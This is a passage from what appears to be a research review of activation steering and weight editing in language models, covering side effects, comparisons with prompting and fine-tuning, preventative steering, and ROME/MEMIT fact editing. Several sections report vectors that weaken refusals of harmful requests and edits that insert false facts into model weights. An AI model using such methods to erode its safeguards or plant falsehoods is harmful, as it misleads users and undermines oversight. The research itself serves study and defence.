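In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A thorough answer has room to mention what is uncertain, while an answer that focuses on what the model doesn't know may cover less of the topic. Among pairs in which each behavior affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. When the team repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, at least 95% of these opposite-sign pairs kept the same signs in both halves, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

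Researchers have often tried to predict side effects from the angle between two steering vectors. They usually measure it with cosine similarity, the cosine of that angle, which is the same whichever of the two behaviors is steered. If steering toward thoroughness raises disclosure by 0.3, but steering toward disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.2, cosine similarity gives the same prediction for both effects and gets the sign of at least one wrong.

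Opposite effects are possible even in a simple model, because the direction that produces a behavior can differ from the direction that later layers use to detect it. Suppose each activation vector has two numbers, and later layers read thoroughness from the first and disclosure from the second.

| Steering vector | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness, (2, 1) | +2 | +1 |
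| Disclosure, (−1, 2) | −1 | +2 |

These vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero and would lead an editor to expect no side effects at all.

Ong and colleagues tried several versions of cosine similarity, and the best explained 23% of the variation in side effects for behaviors they had left out of the fitting. Asymmetry only partly explains this poor result. When the team split each matrix into symmetric and antisymmetric parts, the symmetric part held roughly 60% of the squared effects (counting each behavior's effect on itself), so an ideal symmetric measure could have done much better than 23%. Angles between steering vectors apparently also miss much of what the two effects in a pair have in common.

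The team's own forecasting method treats the steered behavior and the measured behavior differently. From one or two thousand unsteered answers, they fitted a linear formula, called a probe, that estimates each behavior's score from the activations at a later layer. They fitted another linear formula, W, that estimates those later activations from the activations at the steered layer. To forecast the effect of a vector v on a behavior with probe r, they computed

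forecast = (Wv) · r

A positive forecast means that steering should strengthen the behavior, and a negative forecast means that steering should weaken it. Making the forecast requires neither steering the model nor having a steering vector for the measured behavior.

Among the largest tenth of its forecasts, the method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Plain cosine similarity scored 66% to 75% on the same kind of test, a difference that could be due to chance. The method's advantage was clearer when it ranked the side effects of a new vector from most strengthened to most weakened. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity.

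The forecasts were worse at predicting which side effects would be large. The size of a side effect depends mostly on which behavior is measured, since some behaviors change under almost any steering. A list of the behaviors that usually change most identified the largest side effects better than the forecasts did, but making such a list requires an already measured matrix.

### Changes in refusals

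Developers train models to refuse some harmful requests, so a side effect on refusals can matter more than one on tone. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models toward traits not explicitly connected to refusing, and not all of them harmless. Some vectors made the models comply with harmful requests more often, and others less often. The changes were modest for plain requests and much larger for requests worded to get around refusals. The team also tested two of the vectors on harmless requests. The vector that weakened refusals of harmful requests also reduced mistaken refusals, and the one that strengthened refusals increased them.

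Reducing hallucination is a more clearly desirable goal, but steering for it can have the same side effect. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared five steering methods on 18 datasets that cover reasoning and safety-related behaviors. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering the model to stop contradicting the text it was given also weakened its refusals, even when the researchers applied the vector only to prompts that seemed relevant. Steering for the same purpose moved political answers to the left in Gemma 2 2B and to the right in Llama. Average changes in reasoning scores stayed below two percentage points, so a developer who checked only reasoning would have seen almost nothing wrong. The researchers had ruled out most vectors that disturbed ordinary answers too much, which may be why the reasoning losses are smaller than many of those in the capability experiments.

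Researchers disagree about whether the angle between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction predicts these changes. Li and colleagues found that, in the condition where the effect was clearest, this angle explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of their six models. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation in any of their three models. Both results could be right because the tests differed. Li and colleagues counted how often models complied with clearly harmful requests, whereas Ong and colleagues averaged a strictness score over many prompts, most of which gave the model no reason to refuse.

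Even in Li and colleagues' experiments, overlap with the refusal direction may not be the main reason the vectors affected harmful compliance. Removing each vector's component along that direction typically shrank the effect by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the removed component. Either way, a vector at right angles to the refusal direction could still weaken refusals, so an editor has to test for this directly.

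### When a side effect is a cost

A side effect is a drawback only if someone would rather it hadn't happened. Steering Gemma 3 4B toward minimal answers lowered its score for giving examples by 0.92 points. A student learning algebra would probably miss the examples, but a customer asking about opening hours wouldn't.

An edit can have many side effects and still do little harm overall, because near a minimum of the training loss, a weak edit changes behaviors in proportion to its strength but raises the loss only in proportion to the square of its strength. The scores in Ong and colleagues' experiment did mostly change linearly with the edit's strength. Dozens of side effects are therefore about what we should expect from editing a well-trained model, and they are weak evidence of harm. But the team didn't measure the training loss or ask users which answers they preferred, so the edit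 could also have done a lot of harm.

Side effects can also help an editor work out why training hasn't already made a change. If training left a behavior weak for no obvious reason, the editor can check that behavior's row of the matrix for other behaviors that training rewarded or penalized. For example, if a vector against flattery also makes a model less warm, the flattery may have survived because raters liked warmth. The editor can then decide whether less warmth is acceptable.

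### Pleiotropy and imprecise vectors

Geneticists call it pleiotropy when one gene affects several traits. The apolipoprotein E gene, for example, affects both childhood diarrhea and Alzheimer's disease. Sometimes a gene affects one trait through another, as when a variant raises cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease. Steering can work this way too. A vector that makes answers more elaborate will usually produce more examples, because giving examples is a way of elaborating, and a more precise vector wouldn't necessarily change that.

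Two traits can also occur together because their genes are close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited together. This is called linkage, and it can look like pleiotropy until a breeder finds an individual in which the two genes have separated. An imprecise steering vector resembles linkage. If the polite examples used to compute a vector are also longer than the curt ones, the vector will partly represent length. Using examples of similar length would fix this. An editor can try to tell the two situations apart by producing the same behavior another way and checking whether the side effect remains.

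Siu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to make fewer unsupported claims. One method also made the model contradict supplied text less often, while another made it do so more often. Both methods had the same goal, so the difference must come from the methods themselves.

The link between flattery and warmth seems to be partly of this kind. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B Chat with one vector for flattery and another for warmth. They also tried adjusting for the overlap between the two vectors, so that each controls its own coordinate.

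| Steering | Flattery score | Warmth score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less flattery | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, ordinary vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, adjusted for overlap | 51.5 | 42.0 |

The adjustment recovered 12 points of warmth with no increase in flattery, so at least those 12 points of the loss were avoidable. Ogasawara and colleagues think some of the remaining loss is intrinsic. That may be true, but the warmth vector added only 4.5 points by itself, so it may have been too weak to make up the difference. The side effect was also asymmetric, since adding warmth hardly changed the flattery score, but that score was already high and had little room to rise.

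Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, made a similar correction for four values, including social justice and economic considerations, that can shape answers about climate policy. Suppose two vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.7. Adding the first also moves the activation 0.7 units along the second. To move the activation one unit along the first and none along the second, the editor adds 1.96 times the first vector and subtracts 1.37 times the second.

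In Llama 3.2 3B, this correction raised the net steering effect from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. The net effect is the share of comparisons in which the steered answer emphasized the target value more than the unsteered answer did, minus the average share for the other three values. The target's share rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%, while the average for the others fell from 49.4% to 42.9%. Since no change would give about 50%, the uncorrected vectors had little average effect on the other values, and the corrected ones made the model emphasize them less. The correction is therefore more useful for making one value stand out than for changing it while leaving the others alone.

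Putting vectors at right angles doesn't guarantee separate behaviors either. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) adjusted the vectors for five personality traits to be at right angles. In Llama 3 8B, answers steered toward openness scored 2.9 points higher for openness than answers steered away from it, on a scale from 1 to 5, but also 3.0 points lower for neuroticism. With the original vectors, the differences were 3.1 for openness and 3.5 for neuroticism. The adjustment removed little of the side effect, so overlap between the vectors at the steered layer can't be the whole explanation. The text was also less fluent than in the team's earlier work. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the traits are slightly coupled inside the model, perhaps because they go together in its training text. The model that judged the answers may also have treated a pleasant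 tone as a sign of several traits.

The best candidate for a real trade-off is in how readily a model revises its answers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer without evidence, and when it answered incorrectly, it received a note with relevant evidence. The team then trained the models to keep their answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B switched to the suggested wrong answer 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when shown evidence. The same kind of trade-off appeared with another training method and with steering, so an imprecise vector can't be the only cause.

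We would expect this if the model revises its answer whenever a message seems convincing enough. Raising that threshold makes it less gullible but also less open to correction. To improve both behaviors, the model would have to get better at distinguishing evidence from pressure, which training can teach to some extent. When Ma and colleagues trained the models on both goals together, both behaviors improved in 9 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, including the fact-checking case.

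A fixed vector gives the same push whether or not the user offers evidence, so it is better suited to moving the threshold than to improving the distinction. Still, on one dataset, 5 of 36 steering settings improved updating without making the models give in more often, and removing the overlap between the two vectors raised this to 10. But training could already have moved the threshold in either direction, so an editor who makes a model more stubborn should expect to lose some of the openness to evidence that training had rewarded.

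## Experiments comparing steering with prompting and further training

When steering makes a model worse, either the new behavior or the method of producing it could be responsible. If frank answers always made a model less careful, for example, that would help explain why training left it less frank. Harm caused only by the steering vector wouldn't explain this, because training could have made the model franker by other means. Researchers can separate the two possibilities by producing the same behavior with a prompt or further training, then comparing how much worse the model gets with each method.

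### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared steering, prompting and further training on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its 500 concepts came from the labels of sparse autoencoder features, and each had 144 example answers, half of which included the concept. The altered models then answered ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, relevance to the request and fluency.

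The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. An answer with a zero anywhere scores zero, so frequent mentions of the concept can't make up for gibberish. For each steering method and concept, the team tried 14 strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the requests and reported its score on the other half.

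| Method | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained adjustment to activations | 0.741 |
| Training all the weights (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of two averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting's lead came from the larger model, where it scored 1.07 and LoReFT scored 0.77. On the smaller model, both scored about 0.71.

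A direction that reliably detects a concept can be almost useless for producing it. Given one text with the concept and one without, linear probes identified the text with the concept about 94% of the time, but they scored only 0.098 when used as steering vectors. Finding a direction that tracks truthfulness very well is therefore, by itself, little reason to expect that adding it will make a model truthful.

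AxBench is a poor guide to capability loss. Stronger steering made answers less relevant with every method, but an answer that has to bring in an unrelated topic will probably be less relevant whatever method produced it. The benchmark also didn't test knowledge, reasoning or safety.

### SteerScope

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured many more side effects with SteerScope, a set of 15 metrics. They tested 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and training all the weights on the same two Gemma 2 models, again with 500 concepts. One metric measures how clearly the answers express the concept. Eleven measure side effects on relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The other three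 measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the number and choice of examples. To save computation, they ran the slower tests on 50 concepts and trained all the weights for only 20.

The team expressed each side effect as a share of its metric's range and averaged the eleven shares. If steering lowers relevance by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 2 (0.22 of the range), lowers exam accuracy by 11 percentage points, and changes nothing else, the combined side effect is (0.22 + 0.11) / 11 = 0.03. The average can therefore be small even when losses in one or two areas are serious.

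No steering method increased concept expression more than the better of the two prompts without also causing a larger combined side effect. A-PSR, a trained method that intervenes at every layer, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with concept expression. Trained interventions generally had better trade-offs than directions computed directly from activations, perhaps because training accounts for an intervention's effect on the text.

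The result doesn't depend much on how much weight each metric gets. Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, more than 99.8% of the draws had no competitor that beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figure was still 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

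This result is weaker than it may sound, because A-PSR also produced more of the concept than the prompt did. A prompt has no strength setting, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same prompt would harm the answers if it produced as much of the concept. A simpler prompt gives some indication. It used fixed wording that told the model to bring in the concept even if the answer made no sense, whereas for the better prompt a language model wrote a separate instruction for each concept. The table shows changes from the unsteered 9-billion-parameter model on English requests, on scales from 0 to 2.

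| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed-wording prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Difference of two averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The fixed-wording prompt greatly reduced relevance without any vector, so some of this loss probably comes from forcing a topic into the response. But A-PSR produced nearly as much of the concept with less than half the loss of relevance, so the method matters too. The loss of fluency looks more like an effect of intervening in the model, since the fixed-wording prompt caused none. The ordinary steering vector did worse than the tailored prompt on all three measures.

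Side effects were often worse in languages other than English. Yang and colleagues compared 13 methods, including prompts, that had a clear effect on the smaller model. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most of them introduced the concept about as well as in English, but 11 reduced the relevance of responses more and nine reduced fluency more. Someone who tested a vector only in English would probably have underestimated the harm.

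A-PSR also needs more examples than many people who steer models would collect. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, it raised the overall AxBench score by 0.63 on the smaller model and 0.91 on the larger. The tailored prompt, which needs no examples, raised it by 0.79 and 1.06.

### Weak steering that improved other scores

Some weak interventions in SteerScope improved scores they weren't aimed at. To find out why, Yang and colleagues reversed the steering directions and measured MMLU accuracy on the smaller model. The gains disappeared or turned into losses, so they depended on the direction of steering and not merely on a small disturbance. They attribute this to entanglement between concepts.

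The pattern also fits a model that isn't exactly at an optimum for exam questions. Suppose that steering at strength m changes the exam score by 2m − 4m² points. The score then rises by 0.25 points at a strength of 0.25 and falls by 0.75 points at −0.25. At an optimum for the exam, there would be no 2m term, and steering at 0.25 in either direction would lower the score by 0.25 points. So a gain in one direction and a loss in the other is evidence that the score has a slope at zero strength.

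A gain on one exam can come with a loss on other texts, as in the example of legal texts and programs, so SteerScope's MMLU gain is not evidence that training missed an improvement with no downside. SteerScope's MMLU scores are also averages over hundreds of concepts, most of them unrelated to exams, so the gain may come from something the vectors share, such as a push toward the style of the example answers.

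### Why a prompt may do less damage

An instruction in the prompt also changes a model's activations, so prompting is a kind of steering. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured the change by running the same answer through a model with and without the instruction and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. They designed A-PSR to imitate the prompt's pattern. At each layer,

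steered activation = activation + m × max(0, w · activation + b) × v

where v is the steering vector, m is the steering strength, and training sets w, b and v. When w · activation + b is negative, the push is zero and the token's activation stays as it was.

This selectivity could explain part of the prompt's advantage in SteerScope. An instruction to mention the Golden Gate Bridge has little effect when a model only has to choose among the answers to an exam question, but a fixed vector still disturbs the choice.

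But selectivity can't be the whole explanation, because fixed vectors can also do well. Heyman and Vandeputte made models malicious, flattering or prone to making things up, and adjusted each method until its answers were about as coherent as prompted ones. The table shows how strongly the answers expressed the trait, out of 100.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of two averages, one layer | 28.9 | 34.8 |
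| Trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector with varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength, all layers (A-PSR) | 92.5 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 71.6 |

The traits and the level of coherence are the same in every row, so the large differences must come from the methods. The last three rows show that these traits mostly don't conflict with coherent writing, though someone who tried only the method in the first row might conclude that they do.

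The trained vectors in this table were trained to reproduce the activations that a prompt causes. Adding vectors at a single layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, and later layers partly corrected the difference. This supports the idea that much of the damage comes from abnormal activations. A prompt avoids most of that damage because it works through the model's ordinary input, which every layer was trained to handle.

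Adding steering to a prompt can also improve results. On formatting instructions, such as a required number of sections, adding a trained intervention to the prompt raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance from 85.7% to 93.1%, while coherence hardly changed. Three smaller models also complied more often but lost two to six points of coherence. The intervention was trained on such instructions, so lag may reasonably explain why training hadn't already produced the gain.

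### Training around a vector

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that researchers have compared steering with further training less often. Existing comparisons only partly support the objection that an editor could simply train the model instead. On AxBench, further training beat nearly all steering methods, but in SteerScope, A-PSR scored better overall than either LoRA or training all the weights. Adila and colleagues trained activation changes that came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of training all the weights, while adjusting only 0.04% as many numbers, but they didn't study side effects in depth. The further training in AxBench and SteerScope also used very few examples, so its performance is weak evidence of what a developer could achieve with a full training run.

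Later training can counteract an edit that it conflicts with. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes building a steering edit into a model's weights and then training the model on ordinary tasks. The training could undo much of the edit's effect on behavior while leaving the edited weights almost unchanged. The size of this loss depended on how strongly the training pushed against the behavior.

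Preventative steering uses this ability to help the editor. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025) for developers whose training examples might teach a model an unwanted trait. It has four steps.

1. Compute a steering vector for the trait in the usual way, from contrasting answers.
2. Add the vector to the activations during further training, so that the model shows more of the unwanted trait.
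3. Let training adjust the weights while the vector is in place.
4. Remove the vector when training is finished.

Suppose a model's flattery is at level 1 and the new examples call for level 5. In the simplest picture, training changes the weights only enough to make up the part of the increase that the vector doesn't already supply.

| Flattery added by the vector | Change learned by the weights | Flattery after removing the vector |
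|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 5 |
| 3 | +1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | −2 | −1 |

In the last row, the vector adds more flattery than the examples contain. Training counteracts the excess, and the model ends up less flattering than it started.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, observed this push while training Qwen2.5 7B on malicious answers. The training loss was lowest at a steering strength of about 0.75. Above that, the loss rose and training began to push the activations away from malice. The trained model scored about 92 out of 100 for malice without the vector, 63 with the vector at a strength of 1, 33 at a strength of 2 and 3 at a strength of 9. When the starting model was already malicious, training with the vector left it 61 points less malicious than ordinary training did.

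The simple picture is incomplete, however. It implies that the model should learn no malice at a strength of 1, which is past the lowest loss. Grant and colleagues also removed the part of the training signal along the vector's direction, without adding the vector. The model became just as malicious, presumably because training could produce the trait through other directions.

For this method, the editor can easily explain why training hasn't already made the edit. Training on the new examples rewards a trait that the editor doesn't want, so the training and the edit have different aims, and the editor can name the effect that training would penalize.

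### Capability after preventative steering

Chen and Arditi compared preventative steering with ordinary steering at run time in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events that happened after its original training. They suspected this would also make the model hallucinate more, because a new fact resembles a made-up one to a model. They then looked for the strength at which each kind of steering returned hallucination to its original level.

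| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6% |
| Ordinary further training | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |
| Ordinary training, then steering at run time | 37% |

Steering at run time also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, while preventative steering preserved it. Both kinds of steering reduced hallucination equally, so the 42-point difference between them must come mostly from the method. At most about 14 of the 56 points lost at run time could result from reducing hallucination. Even those 14 may be avoidable, although some loss would be natural if a model that is less likely to guess is also less likely to state facts it has just learned.

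Chen and Arditi also used the method on harmless medical examples, where there was nothing to prevent. Flattery and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero, consistent with the last row of the flattery example. MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

Preventative steering can interfere with learning in ways that MMLU doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues wrote all the malicious training answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that a good defense should let the model learn. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals. Preventative steering at a strength of 2 reduced this to 50.8%, and stronger steering reduced it further.

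A prompt can also take the vector's place during training. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it after training. Samyani and colleagues (2026), in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems in which the user had already proposed the correct answer. Such training can also teach a model to agree with wrong answers. Preventative steering reduced this more than inoculation prompting did, without making the model worse at solving the problems. But a vector computed from less closely related prompts did worse than inoculation prompting. The post also reports that both methods eliminated broader misbehavior in two other experiments. A commenter objected that this misbehavior was rare to begin with, at 1.4% and 2.6%, and that the test had only eight questions.

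### An audit of refusals

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether preventative steering changes refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. They trained the models on examples of flattery or hallucination while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points across the strengths, and coherence stayed the same or rose slightly. On HarmBench, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the results differed greatly between the two traits.

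| Model | Hallucination vector, strength 0 to 3 | Flattery vector, strength 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | From 61.0% to 22.0% | From 8.2% to 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | From 72.3% to 4.4% | From 20% to 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | From 91.2% to 6.3% | From 48% to 48% |

The hallucination vector made the models much safer by this measure but did little to suppress hallucination, which was its purpose. Hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above at every strength. Most of the change in refusals came at strengths up to 1.25, where the scores were still above 96%. Chen and Arditi had suppressed hallucination completely, but they added vectors at all layers, while Tang and colleagues used a single layer. That may explain the different results, though the training examples differed too.

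The starting points in the table show that the hallucination examples badly damaged refusals even without the vector. Tang and colleagues suggest that much of the vector's effect was to counteract this damage. If so, the vector prevented a side effect of the training examples more than it caused one of its own.

With the flattery vector, whether compliance rose or fell depended on the test. Llama complied with more of HarmBench's requests but with fewer of the unsafe requests in another test, XSTest, where its rate fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. The larger Qwen model's compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, while its HarmBench score ended where it began. These figures come from single training runs without confidence intervals, so the smaller changes may be noise. The drops of 39 to 85 points with the hallucination vector are unlikely to be noise because they are so large and consistent.

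Reducing hallucination can weaken or strengthen a model's refusals. Siu and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.1 8B at run time to stop contradicting supplied text weakened its refusals, while another team found that preventative steering against hallucination strengthened them. The two teams defined hallucination differently and started from differently trained models, but someone editing a model can't infer the effect on refusals from the name of the behavior alone.

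### Costs of the behavior and costs of the method

Sprejer and colleagues also combined prompting with Auto Steer. Steering Llama 3.3 70B toward a style that the prompt already asked for lowered its exam accuracy by 7.9 points, although the style score rose only from 3.11 to 3.33 out of 5. They conclude that the steering mechanism causes most of the damage. This is less clear for the 8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell by 13.3 points, but its style score rose from 2.98 to 3.86, so the stronger style might account for some of the loss.

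If the method causes most of the harm, we still need to know why training didn't produce the behavior in a better way. If a prompt can bring out the behavior, training may have produced it but made it depend on a request. The editor can then hardly claim that training couldn't produce it, and has to explain why the model should behave that way without being asked, as the company whose customers all want short answers could.

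A drawback that appears with every method is better evidence that the behavior itself causes it. The clearest candidate so far is the trade-off between resisting pressure and accepting correction, which Ma and colleagues found with both training and steering. But two methods can share a flaw. In the experiment with capital letters, inoculation prompting interfered with the harmless habit almost as much as the vector did, leaving 54.8% of the text in capitals, even though a model can write in capitals without being malicious.

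## Experiments on editing facts stored in the weights

A trait like frankness affects nearly everything a model writes, so if editing it makes the model worse at something, it is hard to tell whether the trait or the editing method is responsible. A single fact affects much less. Learning that a company has a new chief executive shouldn't make a model worse at arithmetic, and if an edit to that fact does, we should suspect the method. The reason training hadn't already made the edit is also usually obvious. Either the fact changed after training, or the new "fact" is false, as in many of the experiments.

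Most of these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and the edited models had at most 20 billion parameters. Their scores are out of date, and the experiments are useful mainly as evidence of how edits go wrong.

### Rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model stores a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the name, which made the model likely to answer wrong. Then they restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Some were just before the answer, as expected. The others were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, and depended mostly on the part of each layer that processes tokens separately.

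That part ends with a table of weights, W, which the team treats as a memory. The list of numbers that enters the table, called the key, identifies the subject. The list that comes out, called the value, carries the facts the model has stored about the subject. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W so that the same key produces a different value. ROME takes three steps to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

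1. Run the name through the model after 50 short random texts and average the keys at its last token. Call the result k.
2. Search for a value, v, that makes the model complete the sentence with "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
3. Change the table so that k produces v:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (k · C⁻¹k)

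Here v − Wk is the gap between the new value and the old one, and C records how strongly ordinary text uses each number in the keys, alone and in pairs. The result is a rank-one update like the smallest kind of LoRA, so ordinary training could have made it too. For another subject with key q, the value shifts by

shift = (v − Wk) × (q · C⁻¹k) / (k · C⁻¹k)

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle itself and should be close to zero for other subjects. Suppose that keys have only two numbers, that the square of the second is ten times that of the first in ordinary text, and that the two are unrelated.

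| Subject | Key | Share of the shift, ignoring C | Share of the shift, using C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Subject that uses the common number | (0, 1) | 50% | 9% |
| Subject that uses the rare number | (1, 0) | 50% | 91% |

C plays the same role here as the table of curvatures in the calculation of the least disruptive edit. It moves the disturbance away from numbers that many texts use and onto the few subjects that share the rare number.

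Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they wrote for this purpose. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. All three scores compare only two answers, so a model that had lost all its stored facts would score about 50% on each.

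### Editing thousands of facts

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once and called it MEMIT. ROME requires the new key to produce exactly the new value. MEMIT looks for the table with the smallest total squared error on old and new facts together, which *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies as the major difference between the two. The solution is

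change to W = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, R contains the gaps between their new and current values, and C₀ is C multiplied by a chosen weight. A larger weight preserves old facts better but stores new ones less completely. The derivation assumes that training left W at the best possible setting for the old facts, so any change to their values adds to the error.

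MEMIT also spreads its changes across several layers (six in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model), so no single table has to change very much. The first layer closes a sixth of the gap, the next closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest.

After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one 98.9% of the time, and 88.6% for rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that had not been edited, the correct answer remained more probable 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row instead left all three scores between 50.2% and 50.4%, about chance.

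### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Three papers from 2024 examined what happens as edits accumulate. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time. At first the models slowly forgot earlier edits and, in most cases, got worse at tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Then a single edit left the model unable to do the tasks, recall the earlier edits or accept new ones. This happened after 100 to 1,000 edits with ROME, and after about 1,400 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT.

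ROME's fatal edit could ruin the model without the edits before it. When Gupta and colleagues made the same edit on a fresh copy of the model, it ruined that copy too. Such edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. Gupta and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of ROME. MEMIT's fatal edit left a fresh model intact, so the accumulated changes must have contributed.

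Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, searched CounterFact for single edits that made a model collapse, which they defined as raising its perplexity on ordinary sentences above 1,000. They found 77 such ROME edits for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B, less than 0.4% of the dataset for each model. Inserting a true fact could also damage a model. GPT-J wrote gibberish after one edit to say that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter.

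The team collected 107 of these hard cases and 107 ordinary ones, then applied each group in sequence. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. PIQA tests practical knowledge of the physical world, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Llama 2 7B | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.3 | 78.5% | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| ROME, 107 ordinary edits | 37.5 | 78.0% | 56.6% | 67.3% |
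| MEMIT, 107 ordinary edits | 99.8 | 70.7% | 47.5% | 49.2% |
| ROME, 107 hard edits | 119 billion | 54.0% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Random guessing | – | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

With ROME, 107 ordinary falsehoods lowered the model's score on each test by less than one percentage point. The hard cases involved equally ordinary facts, such as moving the birthplace of Clint Murchison, Jr. from Dallas to Lyon. The subjects in these cases were mostly single common words at the start of the prompt for the two GPT models, and usually names that ended with a period for Llama. Yang and colleagues left the cause for future work, but it may lie in ROME's formula, which divides by k · C⁻¹k. If that number is very small for an unusual key, the change to the table will be enormous.

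Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four editing methods on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarization and dialogue. A single edit with the worst method, which changes individual neurons, reduced the first 7-billion-parameter Llama model's scores to nearly zero on every task. With ROME, scores fluctuated but tended to fall as edits accumulated. They reported similar trends for Llama 2 7B, which is hard to reconcile with the 107 harmless edits in the table. The two teams drew their facts from different datasets, and a random sample may or may not include a very damaging edit.

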